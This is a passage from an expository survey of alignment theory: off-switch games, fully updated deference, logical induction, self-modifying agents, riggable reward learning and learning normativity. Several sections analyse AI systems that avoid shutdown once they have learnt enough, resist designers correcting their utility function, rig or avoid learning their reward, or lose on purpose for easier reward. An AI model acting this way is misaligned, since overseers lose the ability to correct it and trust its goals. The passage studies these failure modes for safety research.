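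Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human is rational, waiting is never worse than the robot's best alternative, and is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. They call the reasoning "exactly analogous" to the theorem that information has a non-negative expected value, since the robot learns from the human's decision whether U is above or below zero.

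The result depends on the human choosing well. If the trustee makes the right decision with probability r, waiting is worth 0.5r − 0.3, so the machine does better to switch itself off when r is below 0.6. If its own estimate of U were positive, it would act without her if she were unreliable enough. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car shouldn't offer the child an off switch. They also prove that a robot certain of U has no reason to wait unless the human is perfectly rational.

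An agent that is less sure than its evidence warrants will be bad at choosing useful actions to propose, so designers should not make a robot as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that the loss from this excess uncertainty grows with the number of actions the agent has to choose from.

Other researchers have questioned how far the result extends. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, argues that an AI agent might not value learning, and that even one that does might not learn people's actual preferences. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops the assumption that the human knows everything relevant. When each side has information that the other lacks, a robot may have reason not to defer to the human, even if the human is rational.

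### Fully updated deference

In the original game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that with another source, a robot might disable its off switch, learn what it needed and then decide for itself. Yudkowsky develops this objection in *Problem of fully updated deference*. He imagines an AI that has three candidate utility functions and believes its programmers know the correct one. If they move towards the shutdown button while it is pursuing the first candidate, it has evidence that the first is wrong and a reason to let them take over. But it would usually do better to stay on, learn the correct function by watching them and pursue it itself. Once it has learnt all it can, it has no further reason to defer. If it foresees this, it already has a reason to avoid shutdown.

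Logical uncertainty makes the problem worse, because the machine may not need to watch anyone. Suppose it has a complete copy of the trustee's standard and all the facts, and that finishing the calculation reduces the payoff by 0.02, while consulting her reduces it by 0.05. The table shows that it should then finish the calculation rather than consult her. If it finds that the claim is rightful, returning the painting is worth 0.4 more than funding the scheme. Waiting for a trustee who makes the right decision 90% of the time would be worth only 0.36. A designer could keep the machine deferential by making calculation expensive, but cheaper computing would steadily remove that protection.

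This is harmless if the standard is correct, because the machine will then do what the trustee's principles require, but dangerous if the standard contains a mistake. Suppose the programmers left out a principle about claims that lapse with time. The trustee would reach for the switch because she had noticed the omission, but the machine was only ever uncertain about what its written standard implied, and it has already worked that out. Such uncertainty may cover very little. In an example from *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), an AI plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour.

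Yudkowsky considers making the AI believe that people's behaviour is no evidence about the correct utility function, but then it would have no reason to defer to them. If nothing could resolve its uncertainty, its candidate utility functions would amount to a single fixed one. He thinks the AI would need to believe that its reasoning will reach the wrong answer even after taking that belief into account. When he wrote, nobody had worked out how to build such a belief.

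### Options the agent will not take

So far, the trustee has been able to judge what returning the painting is worth without asking whether she will do it, because her standard assigns a score directly to that outcome. In Demski's version, utility is a single variable U that describes how things actually turn out. The agent evaluates an option by estimating U on the condition that it takes that option. This method fails if the agent can work out what it will choose.

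Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the problem with an agent that can take either $5 or $10 and cares only about money. If the agent knows that it will take the $5, it gives "I take the $10" a probability of 0. Conditional probability divides by that number, so the expected utility of taking the $10 is 0/0, which is undefined. An embedded agent may be able to deduce which it will take, because its choice is the output of a program it can study.

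An agent that relies on proof may not only fail to get an answer but choose the worse option. Suppose it must choose between $5 and $10. It searches for a proof about what it would get from each option, and takes the $5 if it finds a proof that this is better and the $10 otherwise. Let P be the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0". If P had a proof, the agent would find it and take the $5. Both halves of P would then be true, the second because logic counts any "if" statement as true when its condition is false. So the agent can prove that if P is provable, P is true. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this about P can also prove P. Given enough time to search, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

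Logical inductors have a similar weakness. As an inductor becomes sure that the agent won't return the painting, its estimate of U given that the agent returns it becomes the ratio of two tiny numbers. That estimate could settle at 0.1 even if returning the painting would be worth 1. The agent would then never return the painting, so it would never see the result that could correct the estimate. One remedy is to make the agent occasionally pick each option at random. This keeps the probabilities above zero and provides feedback, but it makes a rational agent choose some options it thinks are bad.

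### Learning to choose without logical omniscience

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes an agent that faces an endless series of choices. Each time, the agent picks an option, states an estimate of the reward and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. The theory assigns no reward to the options the agent passes up, so it avoids the question of what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently.

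The agent considers a set of hypotheses, which are programs that recommend an option and promise a reward. Oesterheld and colleagues call the agent a boundedly rational inductive agent, or BRIA, if it meets two requirements. In the long run, its reward estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average. And if a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must justify rejecting it by repeatedly following its recommendations and finding that the total amount by which the rewards fall short of those promised grows without limit.

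One of their examples closely resembles the trustee's choice. An agent repeatedly chooses between a sure 0.6 and a bet that pays the value of a remote binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1. Each bet uses a new digit, which the agent can't predict better than chance. The hypothesis "take the 0.6 and expect 0.6" is always right, so the agent can reject it only finitely often. From some point on, the agent's estimates must be at least 0.6, and since they can't overestimate its earnings on average, it must earn at least 0.6 on average. Betting on the digits earns only 0.5 on average, so the agent must take the sure 0.6 in nearly every round.

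Oesterheld and colleagues prove general versions of this result. If an agent can efficiently identify an option that guarantees some reward in each round, its long-run average reward will be at least that high. The same is true if the option's rewards only average that amount, provided they have no efficiently detectable pattern. So a BRIA that repeatedly faces the choice between $5 and $10 learns to take the $10 in nearly every round, because following the hypothesis that recommends it always yields the promised reward.

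They also show how to build such an agent using an auction. Each hypothesis bids for control of the next choice and can't bid more than its wealth. The winner pays the reward it promised and collects the actual reward, so hypotheses that promise too much run out of wealth. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance whose total grows without limit, so even one with a bad record eventually gets another chance. Every BRIA needs more computing time than the hypotheses it considers, but this one needs only slightly more.

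These theorems, like those for logical inductors, describe the long run. Oesterheld and colleagues say that a BRIA needn't bet sensibly on π "out-of-the-box". It also learns only to get the highest reward in the current round, ignoring the effects on later ones. It could learn whether to think or ask if each round included the whole process and the reward accounted for the resources used, but it wouldn't value thinking for improving its decisions in later rounds. Testing hypotheses may also do harm. If a hypothesis kept promising a reward of 1 for giving away the museum's entire collection, the agent would have to try it.

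A BRIA has to observe its reward after every choice, which is the most serious gap for an agent that is uncertain of its values. When the trustee returns the painting, she doesn't learn whether that was worth 1 or 0. She could find out by finishing the calculation, but a BRIA needs the reward before its next choice, and if no proof settles the value, she may never learn it. The museum could use an ethics panel's score as the reward instead, but the theorems would then guarantee only that the agent learns to earn high scores from the panel.

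## Whether the agent keeps its values while it refines them

As the trustee worked through her five tests, her figure for returning the painting went from 0.5 to 0.31 and then to 0.75. On Demski's picture, her beliefs about her values changed while the values stayed the same. Her standard defines a fixed but logically uncertain variable, U, and her estimate of it on day n, Eₙ(U), changes as she thinks.

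The distinction affects whether an agent that protects its goals will choose to reflect. Suppose the trustee treats her present figures, 0.5 for the painting and 0.6 for the reading scheme, as her utilities. She expects that full reflection would change the 0.5 to 1 or 0, with equal probability. If it became 1, she would return the painting, which is worth only 0.5 by her present utilities. If it became 0, she would fund the scheme, which is worth 0.6. Reflection is worth 0.55 on average by her present utilities, less than the 0.6 she gets by acting now, so she should refuse to reflect.

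If she treats the 0.5 as an estimate of U, reflection is worth 0.8, as before. A later estimate of 1 would mean that returning the painting had been worth 1 all along. She can protect U from change and still want to reflect, because reflection makes her more likely to choose the action that is best according to U.

### Agents that can rewrite their own utility function

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) studies when an agent would choose to change its goals. In the paper's model, the agent chooses at each step both an action and the utility function it will have at the next step. The paper compares three ways of scoring a plan.

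A "hedonistic" agent scores each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment. Its best plan is to give itself a function that assigns the highest utility to everything. In one example, an agent meant to play chess through a text interface finds a bug that lets it change its utility function in this way, and it no longer needs to win.

An "ignorant" agent uses its current utility function but doesn't foresee that a new function would change its later actions. It is indifferent to modifying itself, so it may do so by accident and perform badly afterwards.

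A "realistic" agent also uses its current utility function, but it predicts that its later self will act on the new one. The chess agent would therefore keep its function, because a later self that was satisfied with any result would win fewer games. Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, any policy it switches to will also be optimal by its original utility function, at least in the situations it reaches.

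They add that this protection can backfire. If designers implement value learning by letting the initial utility function change, a realistic agent will want to turn itself into one that doesn't learn. The trustee who refused to think was in this position. Designers can avoid the problem by making U the initial function and letting only the estimate change. The theorem doesn't prove that this works for a bounded reasoner, because the model's agents calculate their expected utilities exactly and so have no logical uncertainty.

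Even with a fixed U, two problems remain. A realistic agent will resist designers who try to correct a mistake in U. It may also stop itself from trying options at random, since this usually lowers expected utility. But an inductor may need such trials to correct a low estimate of an option it never takes.

### No expected net update

A fixed U doesn't guarantee that the agent estimates it well. One sign of a bad estimate is that the agent can predict which way it will move. In ordinary probability theory, an agent that revises its credences on evidence can't predict this. In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, a reasoner who knows that tomorrow's evidence will convince them that Miss Scarlet was the murderer must already believe it today.

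A logical inductor meets a similar condition in the long run. Let X₁, X₂ and so on be logically uncertain variables between 0 and 1, such as the values of a series of outcomes. For each day n, let m = f(n) be some later day. Then

Eₙ(Xₙ) ≈ Eₙ(Eₘ(Xₙ))

where ≈ means that the gap between the two sides shrinks to zero as n grows. The left side is the agent's present estimate, and the right side is what it now expects its estimate to be on day m. The later estimate counts as a logically uncertain variable because it is the output of the agent's own algorithm, which the agent has not yet run that far.

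The theorem requires that an efficient program can write down the definitions of X₁, X₂ and so on, and that a program can calculate the later day f(n) in time polynomial in f(n). The second condition allows the later day to be extremely far off. Garrabrant and colleagues prove the same result for the prices of sentences and call that version "no expected net update". London and Mohseni's refinement reflection principle is a related condition for agents that draw finer distinctions among their options.

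A trader can predictably profit from an agent that violates the condition. Suppose the agent values an option B at 0.5 but expects a month of reflection to raise its estimate to 0.7. Imagine two contracts. The first pays the true value of B, and the agent will trade it for 0.5 today. The second pays the agent's estimate of B next month, and the agent will trade it for 0.7.

A trader buys the first contract and sells the second, which leaves him with 0.2. Next month he sells the first contract back to the agent at its new estimate and uses the money to settle the second. He receives and pays the same amount whether the new estimate is 0.9 or 0.4, so he keeps the 0.2 without knowing what B is really worth.

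An agent that satisfies the logical induction criterion may make a mistake like this once, but it can't keep making it forever by at least some fixed margin. Even a single mistake can lead to a bad choice when no trader is present. If the agent values A at 0.6 and B at 0.5, it would choose A today even though it expects to judge B better after reflection.

### Large changes and foreseeable changes

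The condition does not limit the size of a single revision. The trustee can hold a credence of 0.5 today and expect to be certain tomorrow, as long as she thinks the two verdicts equally likely. She can even be 90% sure that her estimate will drop to 0.45 if she gives a 10% chance that it will jump to 0.95, because her expected later estimate is still 0.9 × 0.45 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.5.

However, if the trustee's estimate made several large swings back and forth, she would have some evidence that she wasn't reasoning well. If an agent's estimates lie between 0 and 1, start at 0.5 and meet the condition exactly at every step, the squares of all its later changes add up to at most 0.25 on average. A swing from 0.2 to 0.8, treated as one change, adds at least 0.36 to this total, so such an agent makes fewer than one swing of this size on average.

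### Self-trust and objections to it

An agent can expect no net change in its estimate and still distrust its later judgement. Suppose the trustee thinks that half an hour's thought will make her certain, with equal chances of either verdict, but always certain of the wrong one. The average of 1 and 0 is 0.5, so she meets the condition, but she ought to do the opposite of whatever she concludes. Garrabrant and colleagues point out this gap and prove a further result, which they call self-trust. Roughly,

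Eₙ(φ | Pₘ(φ) > p) ≥ p

in the long run, where φ stands for 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false. If an inductor supposes that its later price for a sentence will be above 0.95, its price on that supposition is at least 0.95, even if it now thinks the sentence unlikely. A companion theorem covers numerical estimates, including estimates of value. Together these results give the inductor an approximate, long-run version of condition M, which Skyrms needed to show that thinking is worthwhile.

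The precise theorem uses a gradual threshold, so a later price slightly above p counts only partly as above p. With a sharp threshold, the theorem would be false. For example, the sentence "my price for this sentence on day m will be below 0.5" is false if the later price is 0.5 or more, so the inductor shouldn't defer to that price. A gradual threshold lets the inductor trust its later beliefs in general without having to trust them about this sentence.

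Philosophers have objected to similar principles for people. In *Evidence*, Dorst (2016) considers a principle called Reflection, under which someone who learns that her evidence supports a claim to degree 0.7 should have a credence of 0.7 in it. Dorst uses a theorem by Dov Samet to show that this principle effectively rules out uncertainty about what one's evidence supports.

In Dorst's example, three engineers have the same evidence about whether a plane is safe. Hiedi's credence is 0.9, Lois's is 0.5 and Mil's is 0.7. Mil had been leaning towards Lois's reading of the evidence but raised her credence out of respect for Hiedi, who is more of an expert than Lois. If Mil then learns that 0.7 was exactly what the evidence supported, she also learns that Hiedi was wrong, so she should lower her credence to 0.6.

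Dorst proposes a replacement called Trust. On the supposition that the evidence makes a claim at least 70% likely, the claim should be at least 70% likely, and the same should hold after adding any further information. Dorst shows that evidence has value in Good's sense exactly when Trust holds. The self-trust theorem has the same "at least" form, but it concerns the prices an inductor will actually have rather than what the evidence supports. An inductor also has more information about itself than Mil does, because it eventually predicts its own current prices almost exactly.

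Another objection is that an agent's later beliefs may not come from good reasoning. Suppose the trustee is going to dinner with the family's lawyer and expects the wine and flattery to raise her credence to 0.7. She shouldn't raise it now, even though a trader could profit from the predictable change. The requirement that an agent expect no net update is therefore reasonable only for changes that the agent regards as reasoning. The theorems likewise apply only to prices that the inductor's algorithm produces, not to prices altered by a fault or an intruder.

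### Values defined by later conclusions

So far, U has been the output of a fixed procedure. A designer could instead define U as whatever the agent eventually concludes, but this would give the agent different incentives. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, use the example of a reward function written in an envelope. An agent that has to maximise the function someone wrote there an hour ago can only find out what it is, whereas an agent that has to maximise whatever function will be there an hour from now can write one that is easy to satisfy.

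Reflection can go wrong in the same way. Suppose an assistant has worked through all five of the trustee's tests, and she asks him to show her two that the family passes. She then treats them as a random pair, although he selected them. The family needs to pass only one of the other three tests, so her credence rises to 7/8. If he can't find two, the claim fails and her credence drops to 0. The probability that the family passes at least two of the five is 26/32, so her credence after the search averages 26/32 × 7/8, or about 0.71. If she asked instead for two tests that the family fails, her credence would average about 0.29.

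| | Average value of returning the painting if her standard fixes U | Average value if U is her later credence |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for two passed tests | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Ask for two failed tests | 0.50 | 0.29 |

If her standard fixes U, neither search changes the value of returning the painting. But if U is whatever she ends up believing, she can raise that value by asking for passed tests, and raise it further by finding an argument that makes her certain.

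The condition of no expected net update doesn't prevent this. Once she has decided to ask for passed tests, her present estimate of U and her expected later estimate are both 0.71. The condition applies to each course of action separately, so it can hold for both searches even though they lead to different values.

The second definition is also circular. If returning the painting is worth whatever she later concludes, then any value she reaches, whether 0.2 or 0.9, is correct, and she has no independent question to answer.

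Self-reference doesn't by itself break a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues show that for a series of sentences of the form "my price today is below 80 cents", the inductor's prices approach 80 cents. But the sentence "my price today is above 50 cents" is true if its price is near $1 and false if its price is near zero, so a trader can't exploit either price. Arbitrary details of the algorithm could then determine what the agent values.

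A counterfactual definition can avoid the problem. Armstrong and colleagues consider an agent that has to maximise the reward function that would have been in the envelope if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still write its own message, but it learns nothing from doing so about what the envelope would otherwise have contained. Christiano's idealised deliberation has a similar advantage, because an agent can work out what the deliberation would conclude, but its actions don't change that conclusion.

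### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

Armstrong and colleagues give precise definitions for an agent that learns its reward function while acting on it. A learning process assigns a probability P(R | h) to each possible reward function R, given the complete history h of the agent's actions and observations. An environment, μ, specifies how the world responds to anything the agent does. The process is uninfluenceable if

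P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

for some fixed set of probabilities P(R | μ). The environment then determines the reward function, or at least the chance of each one, and the history only provides evidence about which environment the agent is in.

At the end of each history, the agent can average the possible reward functions, weighted by their probabilities. It can then average the results over all the histories that a given policy might produce. The process is unriggable if, from every point in the history, this overall average is the same for every policy, and riggable otherwise.

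The main example is a child choosing between becoming a banker and becoming a doctor. The child asks one parent and adopts that parent's answer as its reward function. The banker function gives a reward of 10 and the doctor function gives 1, since banking is easier to succeed at. The same rule can belong to any of three categories, depending on what the child believes about its parents.

| The child's beliefs | Result of asking the mother | Result of asking the father | Learning process |
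|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | Banker or doctor, 50% each | Banker or doctor, 50% each | Uninfluenceable |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | Banker or doctor, 50% each | Banker or doctor, 50% each | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | Banker | Doctor | Riggable |

In the middle row, the parents may disagree, in which case the child's career depends on which parent it asks. But the child doesn't know what each parent would say, so it can't steer the result toward a particular career.

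Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because the agent's policy can't change the environment it started in. The converse holds in a weaker sense. For any unriggable process, Armstrong and colleagues can construct an uninfluenceable one with the same average reward function after every history, if the set of environments is large enough. The two processes lead to the same optimal behaviour.

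The constructed reward functions may be strange. For the middle row, an environment in which both parents say banker has a reward function of 1.5 times the banker function minus half the doctor function. An environment in which they disagree has an equal mixture of the two functions. After the mother says banker, agreement and disagreement are equally likely, so the average of the two reward functions is exactly the banker function.

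An unriggable process can still be unsafe. In another example, a coin toss decides which side an agent plays at chess, and the agent normally gets a reward if that side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the rewards so that it is rewarded if its side loses. The chance that it will be rewarded for a white win is still 50%, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will make the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

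Riggable processes can lead to worse behaviour. Suppose the mother will say banker, the father will say doctor, and asking the mother lowers the reward by 1 under both reward functions. The child still asks her, because it then gets a reward of 10 − 1 = 9, whereas asking the father would give it 1. Yet asking the mother is worse than asking the father under both functions, with 9 against 10 under the banker function and 0 against 1 under the doctor function. Armstrong and colleagues prove that any riggable process can produce a guaranteed loss of this kind after a suitable relabelling of its reward functions.

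An agent may also avoid learning. Armstrong and colleagues trained an agent in a small simulated grid where both parents would always answer "doctor". The agent's learning rule gave doctor and banker a probability of 0.5 each until it asked. The agent avoided both parents and went straight for the banker's money, for a nominal reward of 4.9. It earned −0.1 under the doctor reward function, when it could have earned 0.9. A person does something similar if she avoids thinking about her principles because she knows what she would conclude.

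A value defined by a fixed procedure is the logical counterpart of an uninfluenceable reward function, since the agent can discover the procedure's output but can't change it. This is only an analogy, because the theorems concern uncertainty about environments. But Armstrong and colleagues note that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs, so designers who want an uninfluenceable one have to decide a great deal in advance.

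### Choosing which arguments to examine

With U fixed, a biased search can no longer change what an option is worth, but it can still mislead a bounded reasoner. When the assistant shows the trustee two passed tests, she should ask how likely he was to find them. The probability that the family passes at least three tests, given that it passes at least two, is 16/26, or about 0.62, much lower than the 7/8 she would get by ignoring that question. If the reading scheme were worth 0.7, she would fund it using the correct credence but return the painting using the inflated one.

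If she allows for the selection, her credence after the search averages 26/32 × 16/26 = 0.5, so she expects no net change. If she doesn't, she can predict a rise from 0.5 to 0.71, and the trader with two contracts can profit from her. She has no reason to bias the search on purpose, because U stays the same whatever she comes to believe. But she may bias it by accident, and real arguments have no known selection rule.

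Demski studied an extreme case in *All Mathematicians are Trollable*. His reasoner has computable credences, gives every theorem a probability above zero and revises its credences by Bayes' theorem when it sees a proof. A "troll" chooses which theorems to show it. Demski proved that the troll can push the reasoner's credence in an unsettled sentence as high or as low as it likes without showing it anything false. A key argument in the proof is due mainly to Garrabrant.

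Suppose the reasoner has a credence of 0.5 in x. The troll finds a theorem y that the reasoner doesn't yet recognise as a theorem, and that the reasoner thinks has a probability of 0.5 if x is true. The reasoner's credence is then 0.25 that x and y are both true, 0.25 that x is true and y is false, and 0.5 that x is false. The troll proves "x implies y", which rules out the second possibility, so the credence in x falls to 0.25/0.75, or one third. With suitable further theorems, the troll can lower the credence to one fifth, one ninth and so on. It can also raise the credence again with a similar trick.

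Such a y always exists. Otherwise, a program could use the reasoner's credences to separate every theorem from every refutable sentence, which no program can do. Demski's real-life parallel is someone who comes to doubt the axiom of choice after learning that it implies the Banach–Tarski paradox, the counterintuitive result that a ball can be cut up and reassembled into two balls.

Demski mainly worried that reasoners might be "trolling themselves" by how they choose which proofs to examine. Someone suggested that the reasoner should model how the troll selects proofs, as the trustee should with her assistant. Demski hadn't found a good way to do this. In *You can't beat a troll by predicting it*, he sketched a result suggesting that manipulation is fairly easy, because a troll with less computing power can use theorems that each shift the credence only slightly.

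Sam Eisenstat later found a reasoner that resists the attack, and Demski presents this reasoner in *An Untrollable Mathematician*. It sets aside sentences that contradict earlier results, then assigns each remaining sentence a fixed positive probability of being proved next. An unsettled sentence could always be proved next, so the reasoner's credence in it never falls below that probability. The same argument applied to the sentence's negation puts an upper limit on the credence. Eisenstat also showed that the reasoner's final credences depend only on which sentences it eventually sees proved, not on their order.

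These limits are weak for most sentences. A comment under *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* points out that the fixed probabilities can't add up to more than 1. Fewer than 100 sentences can therefore have a fixed probability above 0.01, and for all the others the guaranteed lower limit is 0.01 or less. A designer could protect a few important questions about value, but not all of the millions of outcomes an agent might have to evaluate.

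If the trustee's standard determines the value of returning the painting, a logical inductor's estimate converges to that value. A biased order of proofs can therefore delay the correct estimate but not prevent it. This guarantee fails if the agent controls the prover and avoids some line of argument forever, or if the axioms do not determine the value.

An inductor can also learn to correct for biased selection over a long series of questions. If its estimates kept rising predictably after a certain kind of search, a trader could profit each time. But both guarantees hold only in the long run. If the trustee has to decide on Friday, the arguments she happens to read first could still determine whether the museum returns the painting.

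## Demski's proposals for learning norms from fallible feedback

A theorem prover corrects a logical inductor, but many value judgements have no comparable check. Suppose a colleague tells the trustee that her five tests are the wrong ones for deciding whether a claim is rightful. Her axioms are those tests and the facts of the case, so no proof from them could show whether he is right. His objection, the decisions of other museums, a professional code of ethics and her own discomfort at some of the tests' results are all evidence she can use, but any of them could be mistaken.

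Since 2020 Demski has been asking how a system could learn what is right from fallible feedback, a subject he calls learning normativity.

### Radical probabilism

Demski's work on norms draws on a theory of when a change of mind is rational. On the usual Bayesian view, an agent should change its credences only by becoming certain of what it observed and conditioning on it. Richard Jeffrey, the philosopher behind the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, rejected this. Suppose someone glimpses a cloth in dim light and becomes 80% confident that it is red. As Demski presents Jeffrey's view, she needn't have become certain of anything that would explain the 80%. She isn't even certain that she saw a cloth, and she doesn't know in detail what her retinas were doing.

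Jeffrey called his alternative radical probabilism. It lets an agent change its credences in almost any way, without becoming certain of anything, provided that nobody can make a Dutch book against it, though the agent still can't raise a probability of 0. According to a well-known betting argument, anyone who departs from Bayesian updating is open to a Dutch book, but Demski points out that this argument assumes the bookie knows in advance how the agent will update. An agent that hasn't finished thinking doesn't know this itself. For example, a mathematician can't say in advance what she would conclude after carefully considering a convincing proof of a result she thinks is false.

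Jeffrey's theory becomes a theory of reflection when logical uncertainty motivates it. Demski says he can't imagine being very interested in the theory without that motive.

Radical probabilism restricts the whole sequence of an agent's credences much more than any single change. The agent must expect no net change in its estimates, and its credences must eventually settle. Bayesian updating doesn't guarantee this settling. Suppose an agent tosses a fair coin but considers only two hypotheses, that the coin lands heads one time in three or that it does so two times in three. The agent starts with a credence of 0.5 in each. Whenever the numbers of heads and tails are equal, both credences return to 0.5, and the next toss moves them to 2/3 and 1/3. A fair coin produces such ties infinitely often, so the credences never settle. A Bayesian can fix this example by adding the hypothesis that the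 coin is fair. Demski replies that the real world is too big to be among the hypotheses of any agent inside it, so an agent should also be able to notice that its credences keep swinging back, and react less.

One commenter asked how radical probabilism could guarantee more than Bayesianism when it permits more updates. It can do so only by adding restrictions, and Demski's arguments that credences must settle and be well calibrated use the betting rules of logical induction. Radical probabilism is therefore better understood as a general outlook that logical induction turns into a definite theory than as independent support for logical induction.

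Radical probabilism leads to norms because a radical probabilist doesn't automatically trust its future beliefs. Demski gives the example of a psychedelic pill that would rewrite someone's beliefs. The agent trusts only beliefs that come from what he calls a "virtuous epistemic process", and deciding which processes are virtuous is a normative question. People can't write down a full answer, even for themselves. Demski extends the point to values, which he ties to an agent's trust in the reasoning that refines and extends them rather than to a particular function. So an agent learning what to value also has to learn what counts as good reasoning about values.

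### Correct usage as a model

Demski set out the agenda in *Learning Normativity* (2020). He uses "normativity" to mean correct behaviour, or roughly what people convey with the word "should". His main example is language. Children learn English partly from what people say and write, including typos and slips that a good learner discounts. Fluent speakers can usually tell whether a sentence is correct, but are sometimes wrong. They can also state rules of grammar, but the rules have exceptions, and linguists are still looking for better ones. Common usage, speakers' judgements and explicit rules are all good evidence about correct English, and nearly everyone learns the language even though none of them defines what is correct.

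People can even recognise performance better than their own. Demski suggests that they could tell if a language system had surpassed its human examples, because its spelling would be flawless and its arguments clearer than human authors' arguments. A system that only imitated people would also aim to reproduce their mistakes.

In a 2021 review for the Alignment Forum, Adam Shimi, Joe Collman and Jérémy objected that language has no single standard of correctness. Journalism and fiction must treat facts differently, and following the rules of grammar especially closely doesn't make a story compelling. They argued that a superhuman writer would be better than people at many separate tasks, each with its own norms, rather than closer to one ideal. The objection counts against using language as an example of a single norm, but it barely weakens Demski's claim that people learn norms without a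 perfect standard, which the reviewers accept.

A commenter under *Learning Normativity* suggested that grammarians fail to find complete rules because languages keep changing. Demski answered that even if English stopped changing today, speakers could still state only some of its rules and would still make mistakes about them. But he conceded that when people keep correcting their usage, and their opinions about usage, the result looks like an evolving language.

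### Learning from a label that may be wrong

*Learning Normativity* sets the goal of a system that can learn even though any piece of feedback may be corrupt. If an agent conditions on the sentence "this plan is good", its credence in that sentence becomes 1, and no later conditioning can lower it. Jeffrey's rule instead lets the feedback specify the credence the agent should end up with, such as 0.8. But the person giving the feedback has to know the right final credence, given everything else the agent has learnt. The order of the feedback can also matter. If one adviser sets the credence in a plan to 0.8 and another then sets it to 0.7, the agent ends at 0.7, but in the reverse order it ends at 0.8.

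Virtual evidence avoids both problems. The adviser gives only a direction and a strength, in the form of a likelihood ratio. A ratio of 4 to 1 means that the feedback would be four times as probable if the claim were true as if it were false. The agent multiplies its odds by this ratio. Suppose the trustee has a credence of 0.5 (odds of 1 to 1) that returning the painting is right, and an adviser labels the plan "good" with a strength of 4 to 1. Her odds become 4 to 1, so her credence rises to 0.8. If a second adviser independently supports the plan with a strength of 7 to 3, her odds become 28 to 3 and her credence about 0.90. She would reach the same credence if she heard the advisers in the opposite order.

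Suppose that, before consulting anyone else, she discovers that the first adviser never read the file and was guessing. Her credence should return to 0.5, but virtual evidence alone provides no way to restore it, because it changed her odds without recording why. Someone could enter opposing evidence with a strength of 1 to 4, but only after noticing the mistake and looking up the strength of the original label.

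To make the correction herself, she needs a hypothesis about the adviser. Say she thinks there is a 75% chance that he has read the file, in which case he labels plans correctly 90% of the time, and a 25% chance that he labels them by tossing a coin. If the plan is good, the probability that he calls it good is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.8. If it isn't, the probability is 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.2. These two probabilities give the ratio of 4 to 1, which changes when she learns more about him.

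| What she knows about the adviser | Strength of his "good" label | Her credence that the plan is good |
|---|---|---|
| Only the probabilities above | 4 to 1 | 0.8 |
| He had read the file | 9 to 1 | 0.9 |
| He was guessing | 1 to 1 | 0.5 |

Demski calls feedback "reinterpretable" if it allows this kind of correction. He wants a system to be able to learn, for instance, that a person's feedback is worse just before lunch, or that people who call something "weird" sometimes mean that it is unusual and sometimes that it is bad. The system should also still be able to use old feedback after its concepts change. If it decides that "fruit or vegetable" isn't a useful distinction, it shouldn't have to discard everything it learnt from labels that used those words.

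The trustee's correction was easy because the example gave her both hypotheses about the adviser and certain knowledge of which was true. A general system would have to learn such hypotheses from feedback as fallible as the original label. Jérémy and his co-reviewers object that learning what people really mean by their feedback restates the problem instead of solving it.

### Doing without a final loss function

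Machine learning usually requires a loss function, a formula that scores how badly a system is doing so that training can reduce the score. Demski thinks nobody can write down a fully satisfactory one for good behaviour. Designers might therefore let the system learn people's values, but they would then need a loss function for that learning, and a bad one might reward the system for manipulating people. They could let the system learn how to learn values, but that would need a loss function too. Each step back seems to help, because a rough formula for learning values does less damage than a rough list of values, but it leaves designers with a new formula to get right.

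Demski proposes that the system should learn at every level. Since there are infinitely many levels and people can comment on only a few, lessons from one level have to carry over to the others. His example is Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, which is a reasonable starting rule for choosing between theories of physics, of human values or of how to learn human values. In *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* (2021), he argues that this sharing is essential because a system that was very unsure how to learn could hardly learn anything at the levels below. He clarifies in a comment there that the system needn't sort its thoughts into numbered levels, but it has to be able to take in a remark about value uncertainty as readily as one about a painting.

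The reviewers point out that a principle shared by all levels still needs checking, and ask what would provide feedback on how the system applies Occam's razor. They also note that the plan assumes people don't find increasingly important lessons at higher levels. If they did, no finite amount of teaching would be enough. Demski has no theorem that rules this out. In reply to a comment by Shimi under an earlier post, he said that teaching could stop once the machine was about as uncertain as its teachers, and uncertain about the same things.

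### Feedback on the reasoning itself

People sometimes object to how someone reached an answer even when they can't fault the answer itself. Demski thinks some dangerous behaviour can be corrected only by objecting to the reasoning behind it. Suppose a machine gets a reward whenever a person presses a button, and concludes that the button is what matters. This is the most accurate theory of its rewards, so no pattern of rewards counts against it. A person who could inspect the machine's reasoning could say directly that this is the wrong way to think about reward.

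Bayesian learning permits such feedback, since a person can tell the system to give a hypothesis a probability of 0. But the system doesn't learn anything general from this. For example, a system might have four hypotheses, each a computer program with a credence of 0.25. Programs A and B start with the same suspicious code. An inspector finds that A is malicious and deletes it. The remaining credences must add up to 1, so each rises to 1/3, including B's, even though the discovery about A was a reason to suspect B. An inspector would have to find and delete every malicious program one at a time.

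A designer could add a second set of hypotheses that evaluate the first set and learn from the inspector which code is suspicious. But the second set might also contain malicious hypotheses, and nothing evaluates those. Demski therefore wants feedback to reach the whole process, including the parts that interpret feedback.

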